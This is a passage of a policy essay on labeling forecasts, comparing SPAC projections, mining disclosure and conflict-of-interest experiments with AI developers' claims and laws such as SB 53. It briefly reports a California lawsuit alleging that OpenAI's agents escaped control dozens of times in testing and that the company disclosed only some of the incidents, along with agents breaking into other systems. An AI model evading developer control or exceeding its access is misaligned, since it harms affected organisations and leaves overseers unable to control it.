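Dambra and colleagues collected the investor presentations for 480 mergers announced between 2010 and mid-2022. Of these, 390 included revenue forecasts. Among the 373 companies that forecast several years, the median predicted growth was 39 percent a year and the mean almost 68 percent.

The researchers could compare forecast and actual revenue for 231 companies in the first financial year after the merger. On average, forecasts exceeded actual revenue by 119 percent, but the median excess was only 5 percent. A minority of enormous misses raised the average. For example, a company that forecasts $10 million in revenue and takes in $1 million has an error of 900 percent. Half of the forecasts were between 5 percent too low and 35 percent too high, which is respectable for young businesses.

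The misses were concentrated among companies that promised the fastest growth. The researchers ranked the companies by predicted growth and divided them into quarters.

| | Slowest predicted growth | Fastest predicted growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast above actual first-year revenue, on average | 26% | 387% |
| Share price gain around the announcement | 1.4% | 7.8% |
| Small investors' net buying, as a share of their trading | 1.6% | 12.4% |
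| Return over the next year compared with similar companies | 19 points behind | 61 points behind |
| Companies facing a class action over misleading statements | 9% | 28% |

Small investors bought more when the forecast was bolder. Institutional investors, who are best able to check a forecast, showed no consistent response, so they seem largely to have ignored it. Crawford and Sobel's model would predict roughly this from listeners who know the speaker's bias, whereas the small investors behaved as if they did not know it.

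*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (2022) covers mergers from 2004 through 2021 and finds that only 35 percent of companies with observable revenue met or beat their projections. The share was lower for forecasts further ahead. Projected growth was about three times what comparable companies achieved. The two papers' findings are consistent, since most companies missed their projections in the first year, many of them narrowly, and results were worse for more distant years.

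None of this proves that the forecasts caused the losses. Companies in the fastest-growing quarter of companies were 7 years old on average and only 28 percent reported revenue for the previous year, while those in the slowest-growing quarter averaged 24 years old and nearly all reported revenue. Young companies without revenue often disappoint, whether or not they publish a forecast. The link between bold forecasts and later misses also weakened once the researchers accounted for past revenue, and they ask readers to treat the results as associations.

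The safe harbor was supposed to prevent these lawsuits, and the researchers read them as a sign that companies could not count on the law as a "license to lie". But allegations do not prove wrongdoing, and shareholders who lose 60 percent of their money sue more often, regardless of what companies had told them.

### What the SEC changed in 2024

The SEC adopted new rules in January 2024, and most took effect that July. SEC's *Special Purpose Acquisition Companies, Shell Companies, and Projections* (2024) describes the parts that concern forecasts:

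- Blank-check companies can no longer use the 1995 safe harbor.
- A filing that contains projections for such a merger must state their purpose, who prepared them, and the main assumptions behind them.
- It must also state whether the projections still reflect what management or the board thinks, as of the latest practicable date.
- Where the SPAC registers shares for the merger, the private company must sign the registration statement too, which exposes it to liability for the contents.

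A requirement for an up-to-date view would also suit AI timelines, which executives such as Amodei have revised in passing during interviews.

In the same package, the SEC revised its general guidance on projections in any company's filings. The revision covers how a company should distinguish projections that have no operating history behind them, and how prominent they should be. This is a weaker version of the mining labels, with no categories and no outside signer, and the company still decides what counts as a reasonable assumption.

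The rules came too late for a clean test of their effects. SPACs raised more than half of all the money in US initial public offerings in 2021, but their number fell steeply in the first half of 2022, two years before the rules took effect. Companies also take the rules into account when choosing how to go public, so those that use SPACs now differ from those that did before.

Yao therefore built a model of how companies go public and simulated the reform. In his simulation, equal liability blocks 115 weak mergers among 6,592 private companies, and less sophisticated investors save about $50 million per blocked merger, or $5.75 billion in total. But many sound companies lose a useful way to raise money, which lowers their combined value by about $9.80 billion. That estimate is a little rough, since his average loss of $1.64 million per company, multiplied by all 6,592 companies, gives $10.8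 billion. Using the $9.80 billion figure, the reform costs market participants about $4 billion more than it saves.

That conclusion depends on valuing a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. The savings go to small investors who took a forecast too literally, and the costs fall on companies that had already raised at least $100 million in their latest round. The rule would break even if a dollar saved by the small investors counted as much as $1.70 of company value, and a regulator whose job is to protect investors might easily weigh them that way. Yao himself prefers clearer disclosure of assumptions and downside scenarios, with a standard way of presenting uncertainty, to a return to rules that discourage forecasts altogether.

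American policy thus moved in opposite directions in the two industries. The SEC allowed mining companies to publish speculative figures if the figures were labeled and someone signed for them, while it kept SPAC forecasts legal but made them riskier to publish. Yao's proposal would bring the SPAC rules closer to the mining rules.

### Telling listeners about the adviser's interest

Disclosure rules often take the easier route of telling listeners that the speaker has something to gain, rather than requiring labels and verification. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy for dealing with conflicts of interest includes disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether disclosure helps.

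In one experiment, people estimated the value of coins in jars and were paid for accuracy. They saw each jar briefly and from a distance, but got advice from someone who could examine it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more when the estimate was high. Only some of the estimators with the second kind of adviser were told how the adviser was paid.

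On average, advisers with no conflict suggested about $16.50, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24, so disclosure made the advice more exaggerated. The estimators' own guesses averaged about $14, $17 and $18 in the same three groups. Estimators who knew about the conflict took about $6 off the advice instead of $3, but the advice was $4 higher, so their guesses were still more than a dollar above those of estimators who didn't know. Disclosure also reduced estimators' earnings and increased advisers' earnings.

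Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the advisers' behavior. Advisers strategically exaggerate more to make up for what they expect listeners to subtract, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. They also feel that exaggeration is fair once the listener has been warned, which is called moral licensing. Listeners in the model subtract the right amount, but those in the experiment subtracted too little even though they knew about the bias, so they did worse than the model predicts.

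Cain, Loewenstein and Moore separated these two mechanisms in further experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). They also found that listeners discounted biased advice better when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice. In other experiments, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, disclosure lowered people's trust in advice but increased the pressure they felt to follow it, perhaps because refusing looks like an accusation.

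The coin-jar experiments differ from share offerings because the money was small, and an adviser had little reputation to lose and no regulator to fear. Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps, or that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying. Cain was defending his own result, but the point applies well to AI. Listeners can discard advice when they catch the adviser lying, but they get no such clear signal from an executive who sincerely believes an optimistic date, perhaps because optimists are more likely to join AI companies.

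Evidence from medicine is also mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reviews studies of laws that make drug companies disclose payments to doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drugs, both branded and generic. The federal law of 2012 had little effect on average payments and led companies to pay larger amounts to fewer doctors. In states that required public posting, payments to doctors who had received less than $100 fell, while payments above $100 rose. Publicity may shame people who take small sums but have little effect on those with a lot at stake. If so, it may also have little effect on the heads of AI companies, who have far more at stake than any doctor in these studies.

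The experiments tested disclosure, while the Canadian mining rule also limits which figures a company may publish and makes someone check them first. An investor in a gold company learns who employs the geologist but does not have to guess how much to discount the estimate for that connection. Deciding how much to discount is the hardest part for the listener, and listeners did it badly in the coin experiment and in the SPAC market.

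### Which conditions AI forecasts meet

Separation has gone furthest where several conditions held at once. The table compares three kinds of statement on six of them.

| Condition | Canadian mineral estimates | SPAC projections since 2024 | AI companies' forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement on what to measure | Tonnes and grade | Revenue, under accounting rules | Revenue only; "AGI" and "research intern" mean what the speaker decides |
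| Labels tied to evidence | Five categories and the exploration target | Guidance on projections without a track record | None shared across companies |
| Outside check by someone who signs | Yes, for most major new claims | No outside expert required | Rare, and the company can limit what the checker publishes |
| Penalty for a misleading claim | Lawsuits, regulators and professional discipline | Lawsuits and regulators | The same in a prospectus, very little for a private company's essay |
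| Coverage of speech and websites | Yes | Mostly filings | No |
| Estimate cannot change the outcome | True of the ore, less so of the mine | Partly | Often false |

Revenue forecasts meet the first condition, and after a share offering they also meet the fourth. Capability forecasts fare worse. Two laboratories measuring the gold in a rock sample should get nearly the same answer, but OpenAI, Anthropic and METR used three different measures of AI's contribution to research in the same autumn. Epoch AI's ways of classifying research work, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both drawn on, could become a common standard.

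METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest equivalent to a qualified person's report. But a Canadian geologist has to certify that the report leaves out nothing important, so a mining company could not cut drilling results the way Anthropic cut METR's evidence. METR has a reputation to protect, but no professional association could expel its evaluators for bad work.

No rule can supply the last condition. A geologist's estimate doesn't change how much gold is in the ground, so comparing the estimate with later production tests the geologist. OpenAI's announcement of its research intern, by contrast, could itself help bring the intern about. Forecasts about what others will do, such as when competitors will reach a capability, are more like the geologist's estimate and easier to grade fairly.

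Most forecasts that give a date for powerful AI would not qualify even for the inferred category, which requires sampling of the deposit. They look more like exploration targets, which Canadian companies may publish only as a range, with the basis stated and a warning as prominent as the range. Amodei's "hunch" to Patel comes close to that standard, and Anthropic's more confident forecast to the US government falls further short of it.

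## Disclosure rules for AI developers' claims, in force and proposed

Canadian mining rules cover almost everything a company tells the public about its ore, including what an executive says on a podcast. AI developers are subject to several narrower laws, which protect the public from catastrophe, investors from fraud and customers from false advertising. A forecast of when powerful AI will arrive can fall outside all of these laws.

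### California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophe

SB 53, the California transparency law that Anthropic endorsed, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The law added California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, under which a developer of the most advanced models may not make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how it manages that risk. The largest developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban covers statements outside the documents the law requires, so an essay or an interview can break it.

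The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (not counting falls in share prices). The harm must arise in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

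The ban covers some forecasts, because a risk concerns the future. A company that said its next model could not possibly help anyone make a biological weapon would be making such a forecast. The ban does not cover Anthropic's forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, unless somebody ties it to a catastrophe, or Amodei's hope of curing most diseases.

The ban exempts statements made in good faith only if they were also reasonable under the circumstances. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, lawmakers added this exception late and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The reduced maximum equals about 22 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its early 2026 rate.

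The ban's wording also covers exaggerated dangers. Securities law gives companies little reason to avoid extra warnings, but a California prosecutor could in principle pursue a company that invented a danger to impress investors or frighten lawmakers. If Sacks was right that Anthropic's warnings were a deliberate strategy of fear-mongering, this would be the law to use against it, although bad faith would be very hard to prove when so many of the company's researchers share the fear.

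The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Fortune, 2026). The dispute shows that the law makes a company's framework enforceable as written, which gives the company a reason to word it loosely.

On November 16, 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, California brought a larger case, suing OpenAI under its general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026),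 the state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. OpenAI answered that it had published a detailed technical report and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

These allegations concern what OpenAI did and how it described it, so a court can settle them with logs and emails. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each undisclosed incident as one violation, the two OpenAI entities would owe about $265,000 in total for the 53 or so incidents. A court could also count each person misled, which would make the sum far larger.

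GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The checking has been the weaker part so far. The attorney general complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

### New York and the European code

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the National Law Review, it originally banned only "knowingly" false or misleading statements in documents that companies produced under the act. Lawmakers amended it in March 2026, and the ban now covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's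 *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state now defines catastrophic risk exactly as California does.

New York requires a disclosure that California does not. Large developers must file a statement with the Department of Financial Services, and privately held ones must include information about who owns them, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The regulator will therefore know who profits from a private developer's claims, but nobody has to put that information next to the claims.

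Of these rules, only the EU's code of practice calls for forecasts from companies. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must justify it and state their assumptions and uncertainties. Canada has similar requirements for mineral exploration targets.

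The estimates go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public gets a summary of the framework only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk, and the company may leave out commercially sensitive parts. When von der Leyen gave her budget speech in May 2025, the code did not yet exist and the Commission relied on executives' public remarks. The Commission should now hold dated estimates, with reasons, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that give it misleading information.

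### False claims about AI products

The SEC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already punish false statements about AI, mostly those made by smaller companies. Delphia, an investment adviser, told clients that it fed their personal data into its AI so that it could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". This statement combined a claim about what Delphia was doing with clients' data and a forecast that its AI would pick winners.

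1. In 2021 Delphia admitted to SEC examiners that it had not used any client data in this way.
2. It kept making the claim in its marketing until 2023.
3. In March 2024 the SEC announced a settlement in which Delphia paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC had to show only that Delphia's statement about the data was false, not that its AI was bad at picking shares. If Delphia had used the data and still picked badly, the same statement would have been much harder to punish. A company that describes its present facts accurately therefore has wide latitude in its forecasts.

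The FTC goes a little further, because it expects sellers to have evidence before they make a claim. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, though it was 53 percent accurate in tests on general text. The FTC has also treated forecasts as deceptive when companies used them to sell something. In 2024 it sued Ascend, which had told customers that its AI-powered online shops would soon earn them thousands of dollars a month.

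| Rule | Present facts | Forecasts | Visions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, and RAISE from 2027 | Covered if they concern catastrophic risk | Covered if they concern catastrophic risk, unless sincere and reasonable | Not covered |
| EU code of practice | Covered in documents for the AI Office | Required, with dates and assumptions, but mostly unpublished | Not covered |
| SEC | Covered in statements to investors | Covered in part; often protected by warnings | Usually excused as puffery |
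| FTC | Covered in claims that sell a product | Covered when they are promises to buyers | Usually excused as puffery |

### Proposals for a second document, auditors and scorecards

Chakravorti wants Anthropic to file a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus. He cites Delaware law, which requires a public benefit corporation to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, and criticism that Anthropic's reports describe effort instead of results. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, and he proposes comparing it with the prospectus to find what the prospectus omits. His examples include Kenyan workers who labeled toxic content and a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on an algorithm. He notes that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills. In the new statement, Anthropic would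 have to disclose who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

A Public Risk Statement would be useful, and most of it could be verified, because it concerns harms that have already happened and whether safeguards exist. It would do little about forecasts, since a company could file an excellent statement and still predict powerful AI by a certain month.

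In June 2026 Amodei called existing transparency laws insufficient and said governments should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail rigorous safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office calls the state's new standards for independent AI auditors the first in the country. The registry of certified auditors need not be fully running until January 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*), by which time OpenAI's date for an automated researcher will have passed.

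Public scorecards deal with forecasts directly, but they work slowly. Suppose a company attaches 80 percent odds to forecasts that come true only 60 percent of the time. After 16 independent forecasts, an honest company would expect 12.8 successes, with a standard deviation of 1.6, while the exaggerating company would average 9.6. That gap is two standard deviations, roughly where a statistician would begin to suspect exaggeration, and about half the time the exaggerating company would do better than its average. An executive who makes two dated forecasts a year would need eight years to make 16. Greenblatt's request for forecasts three to twelve months ahead would shorten the wait considerably, because a company could make 16 in a year.

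Anyone scoring forecasts also has to decide what a vague sentence meant. The AI Forecast Ledger counted radiologists because of how it interpreted one. The company could settle the meaning in advance by labeling the sentence when it publishes it.

### One statement, labeled

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026 with its proposal for government testing, makes a typical series of claims. It begins with a fact about the present, that a model called Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws. It then predicts, "Evidence strongly suggests this trend will continue", and says the risk of catastrophic harm will also rise. Finally, it calls for government action.

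The table labels the forecast that the trend will continue, using fields based on mining and blank-check rules, plus a past record. The 90 percent probability is invented because only Anthropic could supply the real one.

| Field | As published | With a label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of statement | Unmarked | Forecast |
| Probability | "strongly suggests" | 90 percent |
| Conditions | None | Computing power keeps growing as contracted; no law or agreement slows development |
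| Resolution criterion | None | An outside evaluator gives Mythos Preview and Anthropic's best model the same budget to search software released after both finished training, and the newer model finds at least twice as many serious flaws |
| Date | None | June 2027 |
| Financial interest | None beside the claim | Anthropic sells access to its models and had submitted a draft share prospectus on June 1 |
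| Past record | None | Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code by September 2025 missed; Anthropic itself was above 80 percent by mid-2026. Its forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 is open |

The criterion could not simply count flaws, because each fix leaves fewer to find and a newer model may have been trained on descriptions of the old ones.

Writing the label separates claims that the original combines. The thousands of flaws are good evidence that models will find more flaws. They are weaker evidence that catastrophic harm will become more likely, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. The claim about harm holds only if attackers gain more than defenders, a condition the published wording omits. The call for government action is a recommendation, and a reader could accept both forecasts and still prefer a different policy.

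The claim about catastrophic harm is also much harder to test. Nobody wants to wait for a catastrophe, so Anthropic would have to choose a milder sign, such as AI agents breaking into another organization's systems without instructions. If Anthropic had written that test in June, OpenAI's agents would have met it in July. A single break-in shows only that such break-ins happen, not that a disaster on SB 53's scale has become more likely, so the forecast would have looked more impressive than it was.

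The label also leaves out much of the original. Anthropic was writing about AI in general, including biology and loss of control, while the labeled version is about finding bugs. A reader could know that the bug forecast had come true and still know little about what worried Anthropic. Readers may also assume that the 90 percent came from a calculation, though nobody made one. A busy official would read the original two sentences but might skip the table that replaced them, and a journalist could repeat the 90 percent without the conditions, as some did with Altman's thousands of days.

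The financial-interest field would also have conflicted with securities law. If Anthropic had written in June that it was preparing to list its shares, it could have lost the SEC's protection for early statements that don't mention the offering. A regulator that wanted to require the field would have to write an exception for it.

### Why honest companies don't volunteer all this

Economists have an argument, now called unraveling, that no disclosure rule should be necessary. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. They can prove it or keep quiet, but cannot lie. Buyers pay what they expect the goods to be worth.

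1. If everyone keeps quiet, buyers pay 0.5.
2. Every seller above 0.5 then gains by proving its quality. The silent sellers now average 0.25, so buyers pay them 0.25.
3. Sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by proving theirs, and the price of silence halves again.
4. This goes on until only the very worst seller has no reason to speak. Buyers treat silence as the worst possible news, and they are right.

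Something like this happens in real markets. Alan Mathios studied salad dressings sold before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory and found that makers voluntarily labelled the low-fat ones but left many fattier ones unlabelled. But the fattiest dressings lost sales once labels became compulsory, so some buyers had not read a missing label as bad news. Laboratory experiments by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that senders with poor numbers often withheld them, and that receivers were not suspicious enough when they did.

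The argument depends on sellers being able to prove their claims. A salad dressing maker can have its product's fat content measured, but no company can prove in 2026 that its forecast for 2028 is sound. If buyers cannot verify claims, sellers can lie, and the result is the cheap talk that Crawford and Sobel described, in which only coarse messages carry information.

Buyers can treat a seller's silence as bad news only if they know the seller has evidence to disclose. In 1985, Ronald Dye worked out what happens when some sellers have none. If half have none, buyers cannot assume the worst of a silent seller, because it may have nothing to present. Sellers with evidence then stay silent whenever their quality is below about 0.41. Even if nine in ten have evidence, those with quality below about 0.24 still stay silent. The public could not have read OpenAI's silence about some 50 incidents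 as bad news, because it did not know that there were more than 27.

AI companies have another reason to stay silent that dressing makers don't have. Proof that AI has doubled the speed of a company's research would please its investors but worry its regulators, so neither publishing nor withholding it clearly shows that the company is good.

A resolution criterion lets outsiders check later whether a labeled forecast came true, though the label itself cannot prove the forecast. Companies that forecast well would then have a reason to label their forecasts, because they could build a record that others could not copy. Anthropic has already done a small part of this with its graded safety goals.

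### Silence and boilerplate

Opponents also use developers' forecasts in lawsuits. In November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop practices that they consider reckless. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the defendants' words. It quotes Altman's remark from 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be "great companies created" in the meantime. It also cites Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". The plaintiffs argue that these warnings are accurate, not exaggerated, and that the companies should therefore be stopped.

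A lawyer reading that complaint would advise executives to say less. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* similarly argues that, under the state's ban, saying nothing is safer than risking a misleading statement. So far the companies have kept speaking publicly. In the first year of SB 53, Amodei and Pachocki both published long warnings about catastrophic risk. They might have said more without the law, though probably not much more.

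A compulsory label for forecasts would probably produce boilerplate. Anthropic replaced numbers with "potentially" in its prospectus, and it could fill in a label with equally safe phrases, such as "conditions: various". Current law encourages this because courts excuse puffery but punish specific errors. Lawmakers could change this by protecting a forecast from lawsuits only if it includes a probability, a date and a test of whether it came true, and the company keeps it updated. Under such a rule, Amodei might have defined "really, really badly", and the plaintiffs would have had to quote his definition.

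### What a government could require

The First Amendment limits what governments can make companies say. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, governments may usually require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. Rules that require companies to state opinions are much harder to defend in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define hate speech and disinformation, because the requirement forced them to take positions on contested questions.

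In December 2025, xAI sued to block a California law that requires AI developers to describe their training data, arguing that it unconstitutionally compelled speech (PPC Land, *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*). The state answered that the law required only "factual and commercial information" (MLex, *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law*, 2026).

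By that test, a company's financial interest and the date of its statement are plain facts. Its past record is factual where the old forecasts included a way to test them, and open to dispute where they did not. A probability is an opinion, so a law that made Amodei state his odds of catastrophe would probably fail. A ban on misleading statements faces a separate difficulty. Courts protect false political speech much more than false advertising, and an essay about AI and democracy looks more like political speech.

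Governments have more freedom to set disclosure terms when forecasts are addressed to them. When the White House invited comments on its AI plan in 2025, it could have asked anyone who included a forecast to attach odds, conditions and a way to test it, and told its staff to give little weight to forecasts without them. Anthropic and OpenAI would have been free to refuse. The same request from the European Commission would have given von der Leyen's speechwriters a range of dates to work with. Governments don't need a court's approval to make such requests, and officials are among those who most need forecasts in this form.

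### Strategic exaggeration

Labels could also make exaggeration worse. In the coin-jar experiments, advisers whose conflict of interest was disclosed inflated their advice by more than listeners discounted it. A label that stated only Anthropic's financial interest would encourage the same exaggeration. The probability and the test discourage it, because a speaker who inflates a number will eventually be seen to miss. Disclosing an interest carries no such risk.

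Companies would still find ways around these rules. They could label only forecasts about things they control, such as the share of their own code that AI writes, and present everything else as a vision. They could also pick easy tests, or publish 20 trivial forecasts to improve their average. A scorekeeper can counter some of this by comparing each forecast with the odds that outsiders gave the same event at the time, so that a company gets no credit for predicting what everyone expected. Treating unlabeled statements as visions would also help, because a company that wanted officials to plan around its date would have to label it a forecast.

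### Authority that a label cannot remove

Barkett doubts that any of this would be enough. He argues that disclosure rules and standards for describing risk have some value but "address the surface of the problem" and do not touch the authority that the essays build. He would rather have public forums where companies must argue as commercial actors, on equal terms with other interested groups, and where somebody names the choices that the essays present as history. He admits he does not know quite how such forums would work when the developers themselves are unsure what they are building.

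The financial-interest field does a little of what he wants, because it identifies the company as a seller alongside its prediction. It cannot get readers to ask whether the technology should arrive at all, because a date for powerful AI, even a labeled one, still presupposes that it will arrive.

Barkett also gives a reason why labels might strengthen the authority he worries about. He thinks the figures in Amodei's 2024 essay make a speculative picture feel calculated and draw critics into arguing about the numbers instead of the premise. A form with a probability, a list of conditions and a test would look more scientific than the essay did. Any missed forecasts listed in the past record would weaken that impression, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company fill in the record.
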